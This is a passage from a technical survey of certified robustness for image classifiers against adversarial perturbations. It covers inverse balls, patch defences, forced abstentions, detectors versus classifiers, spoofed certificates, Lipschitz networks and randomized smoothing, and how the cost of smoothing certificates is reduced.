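For such cases, Zargarbashi and colleagues define the inverse ball. If B(x) is the set of inputs that the attacker can reach from x, the inverse ball of z is

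B⁻¹(z) = {x : z ∈ B(x)},

the set of clean inputs from which the attacker could have reached z. A proof that F is constant over B⁻¹(z) gives F(z) = F(x) for any threat model. For a norm ball of fixed radius, B⁻¹(z) and B(z) are the same set, so the distinction disappears.

In text, for example, a spammer who may insert one word into a message might turn "claim your prize" into "claim your lovely prize". Deleting a word from the received message can restore the clean one, but inserting more words never can, so the defender has to certify the received message against deletions. If the attacker may insert, delete and substitute words, up to a fixed total number of edits, the ball is symmetric again, because the same number of edits undoes any attack.

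### A cheaper check that holds on average

To use Theorem 5.4, the defender has to run a certifier on every query. Mangal and colleagues think randomized smoothing needs too much computation for this. They favour Lipschitz certifiers, whose main quantity a developer can compute before deployment. Zargarbashi and colleagues instead save time with a fast test, which they calibrate on clean images and call a proxy certificate. It limits the share of queries that are both changed by an attack and approved, usually to 5%. This limit holds only on average, but it holds even if the attacker picks the worst δ for every x.

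The 5% is a share of all queries, not of successful attacks. If attackers changed the prediction on 4% of queries, the test could approve all of them and still satisfy the bound. Zargarbashi and colleagues considered limiting the share of changed predictions that the test approves. They decided against it because a robust classifier produces so few changed predictions that this share is hard to estimate.

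The savings depend on whether the defender accepts the fast test's rejections or sends rejected pictures to the full certifier. These are the figures for a standard network on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.14:

| Method | Pictures approved | Network runs per picture | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full certifier | 70% | 2,000 | for each input, with high probability |
| Fast test alone | 56% | 51 | on average |
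| Fast test, then full certifier if it rejects | 72% | 829 | on average |

Both methods use 50 of the runs to choose the label, so using the fast test alone cuts the total computation by a factor of about 39. The combined method accepts slightly more pictures than the full certifier because the fast test accepts some that the full certifier would reject.

The benefit is smaller at larger radii. At 0.5, the fast test alone approved 29% of pictures, the full certifier approved 55%, and the combined method needed 1,512 runs. This is because an attacker with a larger budget can raise the chance of approval more, so the calibration has to aim for a lower rate on clean pictures. With the noise level in these experiments, a target of 5% under attack requires about 3% on clean pictures at radius 0.12, 1.6% at 0.25 and 0.4% at 0.5. Reaching 0.4% takes at least 244 calibration pictures, and with fewer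 the test approves nothing.

Zargarbashi and colleagues also attacked the CIFAR-10 test pictures before running the fast test on them. At radius 0.12, the test approved 45% of the attacked pictures, and false approvals came to 0.7% of all pictures, well below the limit. The method suits a content pipeline that can tolerate occasional errors, but not a user who needs a proof about one picture.

### Recovery and detection of patches

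Yatsura and colleagues apply the same reasoning to patches. If an attacker covers part of a picture with a patch, another patch of the same size in the same place can restore the original pixels. The clean picture is therefore one of the patched versions of the received picture, so a proof about all of those versions also covers the clean picture.

A defence called certified recovery uses this fact. In one version, the defender makes five copies of the picture, leaves a different set of narrow columns visible in each, and fills in the rest with a plausible reconstruction. A program labels every pixel in each copy, and the defender keeps the majority label for each pixel. The columns are wide enough that a patch can affect at most two copies. If all five copies of the received picture agree on a pixel, at least three of them would have given the same label without the patch. The defender therefore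 knows that the clean picture would have given the same majority label for that pixel, without having seen that picture.

Certified detection, the weaker defence described earlier, does not allow this, because its proof also requires the clean picture to pass the check.

Recovery makes the labels much worse, even on pictures that nobody has attacked, because each copy hides about four fifths of the picture. Detection leaves the network's normal output unchanged. For one large network on ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes, the average overlap between predicted and true regions was 56% under detection and 29% under recovery. A defender who wants a proof for each received picture has to accept this loss.

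### How an attacker can force a refusal

Theorem 5.4 applies only when F⊥ returns a label. An attacker may be able to prevent this, depending on how far the clean input is from the nearest input with a different label.

Suppose that F is constant within 2ε of x. Let z be any attacked version, so that ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε, and let z′ be any point within ε of z. By the triangle inequality,

‖z′ − x‖ ≤ ‖z′ − z‖ + ‖z − x‖ ≤ 2ε,

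so F(z′) = F(x). This holds for every z′ in the ball around z, which makes F ε-locally robust at every attacked version of x. A complete certifier would certify all of them.

Suppose the nearest input to x with a different label, b, is at a distance R between ε and 2ε. The attacker cannot change the prediction, because b is more than ε from x. But the attacker can move x by ε towards b, to a point whose distance from b is R − ε, which is less than ε. The ball around that point contains b, so a sound certifier cannot certify it. F would still return the label it gave x, but F⊥ returns no label.

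In the example with single numbers, the clean input 0.40 is 0.10 from the boundary at 0.5. With a budget of 0.06, an attacker can move it to 0.45, where the ball runs from 0.39 to 0.51 and contains inputs with both labels. From 0.35, the attacker can move the input no closer to the boundary than 0.41, where the ball ends at 0.47, so the defender always answers.

An incomplete certifier may fail to prove a radius of ε at an attacked input even when F is constant within 2ε of the clean input x. A Lipschitz certifier avoids this problem if it proves a radius of 2ε at x. It computes the radius from the margin, and a perturbation δ can lower that radius by at most ‖δ‖, so it will prove a radius of at least ε at every input within ε of x.

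Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that a failed check guarantees nothing and, citing 2022 work by Leino and colleagues, that attackers can exploit failed checks to make a model less useful. The harm depends on what happens after a refusal. An attacker might overwhelm the staff who review pictures that a content filter refuses, or repeatedly stop a vehicle that brakes whenever its classifier abstains.

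To measure this effect, an evaluator has to certify clean inputs at twice the attacker's budget. The smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier that Zargarbashi and colleagues used has a certified accuracy of 53.0% at radius 0.25 and 40.7% at radius 0.5. Suppose the attacker has a budget of 0.25. If the classifier always answers, it will label at least 53.0% of the test pictures correctly. If it abstains when the check fails, only 40.7% are guaranteed a correct answer, apart from sampling error. For the 12.3% certified at 0.25 but not at 0.5, the attacker may be able to force a refusal. A score at radius ε therefore overstates how often an abstaining classifier is certain to answer correctly under attack.

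Yatsura and colleagues propose the corresponding test for patches, which certifies clean pictures against two patches at once. The first patch represents the attack, and the second represents the change the defender's check must allow for. This takes nine copies of the picture instead of five, and each copy shows less of it. Even for a patch covering 0.1% of the picture, the method certified and correctly labelled only 42% of pixels on ADE20K and 28% on a second collection of scenes.

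### Detection is not much easier than classification

Some defenders want a classifier to refuse attacked inputs. Such a classifier, called a detector, is robust at radius ε for a clean input x if it returns the correct label y for x, and either returns y or refuses for every attacked version within ε. In 2022, Florian Tramèr showed that anyone with a robust detector at ε can build a robust classifier at ε/2, if computing time is no concern. Refusing every attacked version looks much easier than classifying them all correctly, but by this result the difference is at most a factor of two in the radius.

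Let D be the detector. For each received input z, the new classifier searches the ball of radius ε/2 around z for any input that D accepts, and returns D's label for that input. To see that this works, suppose z is within ε/2 of the clean input x.

1. The search always succeeds, because the ball contains x and D accepts x.
2. Whatever input w the search finds is within ε/2 of z, so it is within ε of x.
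3. For any input within ε of x, D returns y or refuses. D accepted w, so its label is y.

The new classifier is therefore correct at z, even though it may never find x. It is impractically slow, since for a CIFAR-10 image it would have to search a ball in 3,072 dimensions. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) say in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* that the construction takes too much computation to deploy.

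The link between robust detectors and robust classifiers is still useful for judging claims about detectors. If a detector is robust at an L∞ radius of 8/255 on 80% of pictures, a classifier exists that is robust at 4/255 on the same 80%. When the best known classifiers fall far short of that, either the detector is a major advance or, more likely, it has not yet been tested against an attack that breaks it.

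A robust classifier is easy to turn into a detector. Suppose F is robust at radius ε/2 at the clean input x, and the certifier also proves a radius of ε/2 at the received input z, where z is within ε of x. The midpoint between x and z lies in both balls, so F gives all three points the same label. A radius of ε/2, half the usual one, is therefore enough to detect attacks of size ε.

But this proof depends on F being robust at x, which the defender cannot check. In the single-number example, an attacker with a budget of 0.06 can move 0.48 to 0.54 and change the label from A to B. The received input 0.54 passes a check at radius 0.03, because F labels every number from 0.51 to 0.57 as B. As with certified detection of patches, users cannot tell whether their own picture is protected.

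Zhang and colleagues base their detector on the margin to make it fast enough to use. Suppose an attack within the budget ε changes the label from A to B. Before the attack, B's score was no higher than A's. If the lead of one class over another can change by at most K per unit of distance, B now leads A by at most Kε, so the margin at the attacked input is at most Kε. A detector that refuses every input with a margin of Kε or less will therefore catch every successful attack within the budget. If K is proven, this detector is the abstaining classifier of Theorem 5.4, because a Lipschitz certifier proves a radius above ε exactly when the margin is above Kε.

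For ordinary networks, the provable values of K are too large to be useful, so Zhang and colleagues estimate a value for each input instead. On a standard network, VGG16, trained on CIFAR-10, their detectors refused every successful attack they tried within the budget. The estimate was high enough for the proof to apply in only 62% to 82% of these cases. A more cautious estimate raised this share by up to 34.8 percentage points, but the detectors then refused more clean pictures and needed more computing time.

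Those refusals can make a detector impractical. At an L2 budget of 0.5, one of the detectors refused 93.6% of clean pictures on the ordinary VGG16 and 32.2% after the network was adversarially trained. On a vision transformer with a budget of only 0.1, the rate was 3.6%. When the detector accepts an input using an estimated K, the user has no proof that the label is unchanged, because the true K may be higher than the estimate.

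### Certificates on successful attacks

An attacker who ignores the budget can obtain a certificate for a wrong label. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) produced natural-looking pictures that differ from the originals by more than the certified radius. The classifiers mislabelled these pictures and certified the wrong labels. The researchers call such certificates "spoofed".

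The researchers tested smoothed classifiers on pictures where they did not already abstain. In its less restricted form, the attack succeeded on every one. On CIFAR-10, the average certified radius was larger for attacked pictures than for natural ones at all four noise levels tested, for example 0.65 against 0.47 at a noise level of 0.5. On ImageNet, the averages were almost equal at the lowest noise level, 0.31 for attacked pictures and 0.30 for natural ones, but at the highest, attacked pictures averaged 0.64 and natural ones 1.04. To save computing time, the researchers tried only ten wrong labels per ImageNet picture, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

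None of this contradicts Theorem 5.4, which assumes that ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. If the label changed and the certificate of radius r is valid, the perturbation must have been larger than r. Ghiasi and colleagues agree that the certificates remain technically correct, but warn against treating a certificate as a sign that the label is right. Their attack shows that a norm limit can exclude changes that people would hardly notice, which is an objection to the threat model.

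Certificates may also help attackers. In *Position* (2025), a paper on the gap between certified robustness and security, Cullen, Montague and colleagues cite their 2024 finding that attackers can use certificates to guide their search for adversarial examples. No adversarial example can lie within the certified radius, so an attacker need not look there. The researchers conclude that only people with trusted access to the model should see its certificates.

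This does not break the theorem either, because any change that alters the label of a certified clean input must be larger than that input's certified radius. If the radius is smaller than ε, an attack may change the label within the budget, but the attacked input will then fail the defender's check at radius ε. Hiding certificates also has limited use against the standard attacker, who has the model and the certifier and can compute every radius. It helps more against an attacker who sees only the system's outputs.

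### What a user may take a certificate to mean

A certified radius is a lower bound on the distance from an input to the nearest input with a different label. Cullen and colleagues' main objection is that researchers often describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which suggests that the input at the centre is clean. Both clean and attacked inputs can have certificates, so a certificate does not show whether anyone tampered with the input. Cullen and colleagues state this as a theorem and call it a paradox of "detection without distinction".

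One example is a classifier that ignores its input and returns the same class with probability 0.75 every time. Smoothing would certify every input, even though most of the labels would be wrong. Theorem 5.4 holds for this classifier too, because no attack can change its answer.

A certificate for a received input proves that if an attacker changed the input by some δ within the budget, the change did not affect the label. It does not prove that δ = 0. The certificate is often enough for someone who only needs the label, but not for a security team that wants to identify attackers and block their accounts, because a failed attack can receive the same certificate as an unmodified image.

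The size of the radius may not be a reliable sign of an attack. In the CIFAR-10 results of Ghiasi and colleagues, attacked pictures had larger radii on average than unattacked ones. An attacker who is free to exceed the budget can push a picture well past the boundary between labels. Cullen and colleagues suggest that attacked inputs may tend to have smaller radii because they lie close to such a boundary, but they call this a heuristic without theoretical support.

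Cullen and colleagues also worry that the word "guarantee" will lead organisations to drop other security measures, which would make certification "security theater". They answer the objection that a partial defence is better than none by arguing that false confidence could cancel the benefit. This is a prediction about how people behave, and the user studies they cite come from differential privacy, a method for protecting personal data, not from organisations that use certified classifiers.

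A certificate of radius ε for a received input proves that no perturbation within that budget changed the label. A missing certificate is harder to interpret. It may mean that someone attacked the input, that a clean input happens to lie near a boundary, or that the certifier's bound was too loose. The argument that a missing certificate is the only reliable information a certification method currently offers therefore goes too far. It makes more sense where nobody can limit the attacker's perturbation, because the user then learns from a certificate only how large a successful attack would have to be.

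## How guarantees against L2 changes are computed

Most certifiers for L2 changes use one of two methods. In Lipschitz certification, a developer builds a network whose scores provably cannot change faster than a known rate, and the certifier divides the margin by that rate to get a radius. Randomized smoothing works with almost any network, and the certifier computes the radius from the share of noisy copies of the input that get the same label.

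### From layer bounds to a radius

Write S(x) for the list of class scores that a network computes from an input x. The network is L-Lipschitz if, for any two inputs x and x′,

‖S(x) − S(x′)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖₂.

The smallest L that satisfies this is the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can stretch the distance between two inputs. Computing it exactly is impractical for a large network, so certifiers build an upper bound layer by layer.

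A typical network alternates linear layers with simple activation functions. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a constant vector. Adding the constant vector doesn't change the distance between two outputs, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. The most common activation, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so its Lipschitz constant is 1.

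If one layer stretches distances by a factor of at most 2 and the next by a factor of at most 3, the two together stretch distances by a factor of at most 6. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves that the Lipschitz constant of a chain of functions is at most the product of their constants. Multiplying the layer bounds therefore gives a valid L for the whole network.

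The certifier then has to turn a limit on the whole list of scores into a limit on the lead of one class over another. Let A be the predicted class, B any rival, and v = S(x + δ) − S(x) the change in the scores, so that ‖v‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂. A's lead over B changes by v_A − v_B. This is the inner product of v with a vector that has 1 in position A, −1 in position B and 0 elsewhere, and whose length is √2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

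|v_A − v_B| ≤ √2 · ‖v‖₂ ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂.

The worst case occurs when A's score falls and B's rises by the same amount. If the margin is m, the label cannot change while √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂ is below m, which gives

certified radius = m / (√2 · L).

With L = 6 and a margin of 1.2, the radius is 0.141, just above the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 36/255. The formula for a two-class linear classifier has no √2 because its weight vector w already represents the difference between the two scores.

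### Orthogonal layers

The product of the layer bounds can be far larger than the true constant, because one layer may shrink the direction that the previous layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two values and halves the second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Together the layers leave the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1, but the product of their constants is 4. Ten such pairs in a row give a bound of about a million, and the certified radius shrinks by the same factor.

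Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, where I is the identity matrix, and then

‖Wv‖₂² = vᵀWᵀWv = vᵀv = ‖v‖₂²

for every vector v. An orthogonal layer preserves all distances, so no direction is left for a later layer to shrink or stretch. However many such layers the developer stacks, the product of their constants is 1, and this is also the true constant.

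Activations can still make the bound loose. ReLU turns both −1 and −3 into 0, which removes the distance between them. Some designs instead use GroupSort, an activation that preserves the vector's length because it only sorts small groups of values. Brau and colleagues describe a 2025 proof by Murari and colleagues that ReLU networks constrained to a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 can approximate any single-output function that meets the same constraint, if each layer adds its input to its output.

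Ordinary training would soon make an orthogonal matrix non-orthogonal, since each update changes the entries freely. Developers therefore often train a different, unconstrained matrix and compute W from it. One way is the Cayley transform. From a free matrix θ the developer forms B = θ − θᵀ, then

W = (I + B/2)(I − B/2)⁻¹,

which is orthogonal for every θ. For two-by-two matrices, B contains a single free number b, and W is a rotation by an angle of 2·arctan(b/2). Training can change b in any way and the layer remains a rotation.

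Björck orthogonalization repeatedly replaces W with W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)). For a one-by-one matrix that starts at 0.5, the results are 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 1.00 to two decimals. Values that start below 1 never exceed 1, so the layer does not stretch distances even if the developer stops early. A training penalty on non-orthogonal weights only pulls them towards orthogonality, and Brau and colleagues warn that this gives no strict bound.

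Checking an input takes one forward pass, a single run of the network. The developer computes W and L once, after training, and L holds for every input. For each query, the certifier takes the network's scores, subtracts the second-highest from the highest and divides the difference by √2 · L, without having to search the ball around the input. Some designs need more computation per run because they recompute part of a layer for each picture or switch to a frequency representation and back.

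### Large margins and sound constants

A small Lipschitz constant is useful only if the margins are large enough. Brau and colleagues compared two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 that fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24. To get radii of this size, developers add a penalty during training whenever the correct class leads by less than √2 · L · ε. BRONet, a 2025 design, reduces the penalty for images that already exceed the target, so training concentrates on the others.

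The mathematics behind the certificate is exact, but the program that computes it can introduce errors. Power iteration, the usual way to compute a spectral norm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the radius too large. If L is really 1.25 and the program uses 1, it overstates every radius by 25%. Gram iteration approaches the true value from above, so stopping early does not overstate the radius.

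Rounding errors also matter. Brau and colleagues cite work by Tobler and colleagues, who checked a Lipschitz certifier with formal proof software and found flaws in its implementation that an attacker could exploit, although the theorem still holds. In one demonstration, the certifier approved 98.42% of MNIST test pictures at an L2 radius of 1.58, but attacks within that distance succeeded on more pictures than this percentage allows.

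### A classifier made of noisy votes

Randomized smoothing starts from a base classifier f, which may be any function that returns a label. The developer chooses a noise level σ. To classify x, the method adds an independent random number to every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and asks for f's label. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give:

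g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + η) = c), with η drawn from N(0, σ²I).

N(0, σ²I) is the noise distribution, p_A is the probability of the most likely label A, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up B. The certificate covers g but not f, whose label may still change under a tiny perturbation.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that g returns A for every attacked input x + δ with

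‖δ‖₂ < R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. The radius grows with the noise level and the gap between the two probabilities.

The noise is much larger than the attacks it protects against. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a typical noise vector has length 0.5 × √3,072, or about 28, while certified radii are around 1. Adding a small δ shifts this wide cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the vote shares cannot change much.

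### The worst case is a flat boundary

To turn this intuition into a proof, we fix a perturbation δ and assume only that f returns A with probability p_A around x. We want to find the lowest probability with which f could return A around x + δ.

Imagine choosing which points in space get the label A. The chosen points must have total probability p_A under the noise centred at x, and we want their total probability under the noise centred at x + δ to be as low as possible. For a point z, the second density divided by the first is

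exp((δᵀ(z − x) − ‖δ‖₂²/2) / σ²).

The best points to choose are those where this ratio is lowest, because they add the most probability around x for the least around x + δ. This is the argument behind the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics about the best test for telling two distributions apart. The ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ, so we should choose every point up to some distance in that direction and none beyond it. The region labelled A is then a half-space whose boundary is at right angles to δ.

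Only the position along δ now matters, and that position follows an ordinary bell curve. Measured from x in units of σ, the boundary must lie at Φ⁻¹(p_A) for the half-space to have probability p_A. Moving the centre of the noise by δ brings it closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖₂/σ. The probability of A around x + δ is therefore at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

By the same argument with the signs reversed, the runner-up's probability is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖₂/σ). A remains more probable than the runner-up as long as the lower bound on its probability exceeds this upper bound. Solving this inequality for ‖δ‖₂ gives R.

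In practice, certifiers usually replace p_B with 1 − p_A, the most that any rival could have. The radius then simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A) and is positive only if p_A is above one half. For σ = 0.5, it takes these values:

| Probability of the top label | Certified L2 radius |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 1.55 |

At p_A = 0.99, an attack of length 0.5 can lower the probability of A to 0.91 at worst, and one of length 1.16 can lower it to one half. The simplified formula underestimates the radius most when votes are spread over many classes. For example, with p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.25, the full formula gives a radius of 0.14, while the simplified one gives no certificate.

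Cohen and colleagues also prove that the two probabilities alone cannot guarantee a radius larger than R. For any δ longer than R, some base classifier with the flat boundary from the proof has the same probabilities at x but a different smoothed label at x + δ. For a two-class linear classifier, smoothing leaves every label unchanged and R equals the true distance to the boundary. The worst case depends only on the L2 length of δ, so Gaussian noise suits L2 guarantees but gives weak L∞ guarantees for large images.

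Real networks have curved boundaries, so the true radius of g may be larger than the certified radius. Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) study this gap in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, using noise drawn evenly from a ball instead of from a bell curve. They prove that the certified radius can be far too small where the boundary bends sharply, and increasingly so in higher dimensions. They also show that the certified radius must be too small if the probability of the top label rises when the noise ball gets larger. In their tests, the probability rose for nearly half of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 pictures. Measuring the votes under several kinds of noise can close the gap without changing g, but the number of noise distributions their general construction needs grows exponentially with the dimension.

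### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues' procedure has four steps.

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent label as the candidate, A.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get label A. Call this count k.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p_A from k.
4. If the bound is above one half, return A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

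The second step must use new copies because a label can come first in a small sample by chance, and counting the same votes again would tend to make the estimate of its share too high. If the first step picks the wrong candidate, the second will usually show that its true share is below one half, and the certifier abstains.

The third step uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, the value of p at which the chance of k or more votes out of n is exactly α. Cohen and colleagues set α = 0.001, so the chance of an invalid certificate for any given input is at most 0.1%. Over 10,000 test pictures, up to ten invalid certificates would be unsurprising. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which protects the short image codes that programs use to recognise known pictures, still uses this two-stage procedure and bound.

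If 99,000 of 100,000 copies get the same label, the bound is about 0.989 and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 1.15, close to the 1.16 that an exact probability of 0.99 would give. If 990 of 1,000 copies agree, the share is the same, but the bound drops to 0.976 and the radius to 0.99.

Sampling also limits the largest radius a certifier can prove. Suppose all n copies agree. The chance of this is pⁿ, and setting it equal to α gives a bound of α^(1/n). For α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, the bound is 0.99993 and the radius is about 3.8σ. Even a classifier that always returns the same label, whose true radius is infinite, cannot get a larger certificate. With σ = 0.5, the limits are:

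| Copies, all with the same label | Largest provable radius |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |
| 24 million | 2.50 |

Larger radii therefore require more noise, which makes the pictures harder to recognise. The ImageNet classifiers of Cohen and colleagues had an ordinary accuracy of 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0.

Larger pictures can tolerate more noise. If each pixel of a 56 by 56 picture becomes a 4 by 4 block in a 224 by 224 version, a program can average the 16 values in each block and cut the noise to a quarter. The developer can then use four times as much noise and prove a radius four times as large. This gives no extra protection against the same visible change, because that change also has four times the L2 length in the larger picture.

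### Predicting without certifying

A system that needs g's label but no radius can use a procedure that takes less computation. It classifies n noisy copies of the input x and compares the votes for the two leading labels. If a statistical test shows that such a lead would be very unlikely by chance, the procedure returns the leading label. Otherwise it abstains. With 100 copies, a split of 70 votes to 20 is enough, but 50 to 40 is not. The procedure returns a label other than g(x) with probability at most α.

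Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds to predict the label of an ImageNet picture from 100 noisy copies, and 110 seconds to certify a picture using 100,000 copies. The prediction procedure abstained on 12% of pictures with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

Even when x has a certificate of radius R, the prediction procedure may abstain on an attacked input within distance R of x, because an attacker can move x to a point where the two leading labels are almost tied.

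### How much of the radius survives an attack

When an attacker moves x to x + δ, the radius falls by at most ‖δ‖₂ under either method. For a Lipschitz network, this follows from the bound on the margin. The attack lowers the margin by at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂, and dividing by √2 · L gives

radius at x + δ ≥ radius at x − ‖δ‖₂.

The same rule holds for randomized smoothing, although f itself may have no useful Lipschitz constant. By the half-space argument, a change δ lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ and raises Φ⁻¹ of any rival's probability by at most the same amount. The difference between them therefore shrinks by at most 2‖δ‖₂/σ, and R, which is σ/2 times the difference, falls by at most ‖δ‖₂. Brau and colleagues derive Cohen and colleagues' radius as a Lipschitz certificate from the fact that each transformed probability has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ.

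Suppose the exact radius at a clean picture is 1.16 and an attacker uses the full budget of 0.25. The attacked picture still has an exact radius of at least 0.91, well above the 0.25 that the defender has to prove. If the clean radius is 0.40, which is less than twice the budget, the attacked picture may have a radius of only 0.15, in which case the defender has to abstain.

For smoothing, this rule applies to the exact radius, and the radius estimated from samples is usually slightly lower. In the example with a radius of 1.16, the worst attack lowers p_A to about 0.966. A certifier using 100,000 noisy copies would then typically report a radius of 0.90 instead of 0.91, and an unlucky draw could give a little less.

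The rule also limits how much an attacker can raise a radius, because moving back from x + δ to x is a change of the same length. For example, an attacker with a budget of 0.25 cannot turn a picture with radius 0.1 into one with radius 0.4. The rule requires the same L or σ at both inputs, so it can fail for a defence that chooses its noise level separately for each picture.

### From differential privacy to diffusion models

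The first certificates of this kind came from differential privacy, which protects personal data by adding noise to statistics. In 2018, Lecuyer and colleagues applied the same inequalities to changes in pixels. According to Cohen and colleagues, this produced the first certified classifier for ImageNet. Li and colleagues (not the group that wrote the *SoK* survey) then used information theory to prove a larger radius. Both radii were smaller than necessary, and in 2019 Cohen and colleagues replaced them with the exact formula for the worst case. Cullen and colleagues call the 2019 approach the best performing of the three.

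The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the certificates are useless if f cannot recognise noisy pictures. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, measured this effect at σ = 0.5. On CIFAR-10, a smoothed network classified 8.4% of pictures correctly after training only on clean pictures, and 63.4% after training with added noise. On ImageNet, the figures were 0.4% and 56.5%. Basic smoothing therefore requires a separate network trained for each noise level.

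In 2022, Carlini and colleagues removed this requirement with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures. Their method adds noise to the input as usual, then scales the result to match the stage of the diffusion process with the same proportion of noise. The diffusion model estimates the clean picture in one step, and an ordinary classifier labels the estimate. The certifier repeats this for every noisy copy and counts the labels.

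The diffusion model and the classifier together form the base classifier f. Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds for any f, so their certificate needs no new proof and remains valid even when the diffusion model cleans a picture badly. Poor cleaning does lower p_A, and therefore the radius. The developer no longer has to retrain the classifier, but must now also run the diffusion model on each of the 100,000 copies.

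### Cheaper smoothing certificates

Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures at 110 seconds each would take more than 1,500 hours on one graphics processor. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer, Lin and colleagues needed 691 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 picture with a small network. Much recent work on smoothing tries to reduce this computing time.

The safest way to reduce computation is to stop sampling early. Voracek's 2024 method uses a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with probability 1 − α, so the certifier may stop at any time. Recomputing the Clopper–Pearson bound after every few copies and stopping when the result looks good would not be valid, because each check adds another chance of a misleading result. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, Voracek's method cut certification time from 9.8 seconds to 1.2 on CIFAR-10 and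 from 123.5 seconds to 24.9 on ImageNet. Certified accuracy changed by no more than about half a percentage point for most radii.

*Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) averages the classifier's scores instead of counting votes. Averaging preserves the difference between a score of 0.51 and one of 0.99, which a vote discards, and can give a tighter estimate from the same number of copies. The half-space result also holds for averages of scores between 0 and 1, so the certificate is valid, but it covers the classifier that averages scores, which can have smaller radii than the one that counts votes. If every copy gives label A a score of 0.9, the exact radius with averaging is 1.28σ, while a unanimous vote over 100,000 copies gives 3.8σ.

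Other methods avoid sampling at query time. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) train a second network, called a surrogate, to predict the vote shares from a single run. They then compare its predictions with sampled votes on a separate set of pictures and choose a correction to subtract that is large enough to offset most overestimates. If the surrogate predicts a share of 0.97 and the correction is 0.03, the certifier uses 0.94, which gives a radius of 0.78 at σ = 0.5. Certified accuracy was within 0.84 percentage points of that from ordinary sampling, and after about 100,000 queries the method had saved as much computation as its training used.

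The proof assumes that each new input comes from the same distribution as the pictures used for the correction, but an attacked input does not. The standard attacker knows the surrogate's weights and can search the norm ball for a point where the surrogate is confidently wrong. Park and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the smoothed classifier is constant around a randomly drawn clean input. But the deployed system returns the surrogate's label, and the proof does not cover that label at the attacked input x + δ. The fast test of Zargarbashi and colleagues also relies on calibration, but its threshold includes an allowance for attacks.

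Lin and colleagues report the largest speed-up, from 691 seconds to 1.4 on the Raspberry Pi, and say that their method needs no noise during training. They run the network once and approximate its response to noise linearly. From this they derive a probability distribution over the classes, draw 100,000 samples from it and apply the Clopper–Pearson bound. The bound therefore covers random error from sampling the approximation, but not the difference between the approximation and the network's real votes. Their theorem limits that difference only when the scores vary little, and the limit includes a constant whose value they do not give.

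Their own results suggest the difference is large. For CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, they report 85.4% accuracy for networks trained without noise, while direct sampling of smoothed networks trained without noise gave 8.4%. If both figures refer to the same base network, most of the labels in the higher figure differ from those a real vote would return. A defender should treat these radii as estimates until someone bounds the approximation error.

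### Certainty, cost and choice of network

| | Lipschitz certification | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Deterministic, if the computed constant is a true upper bound | Each certificate may be wrong with probability α, usually 0.1% |
| Cost of a certificate | One run of the network | About 100,000 runs in the standard procedure |
| Network | Every layer needs a known Lipschitz constant | Any classifier that recognises noisy pictures |
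| Largest radius | Limited by the margin | Limited by the noise level and the number of copies |

A defender who certifies every query needs less computation with a Lipschitz network than with smoothing, which runs the network many times per query even if it stops sampling early. Smoothing's 0.1% error rate has little effect on an average over thousands of test pictures, but it is a bigger concern for a defender whose attackers can submit the same picture repeatedly.

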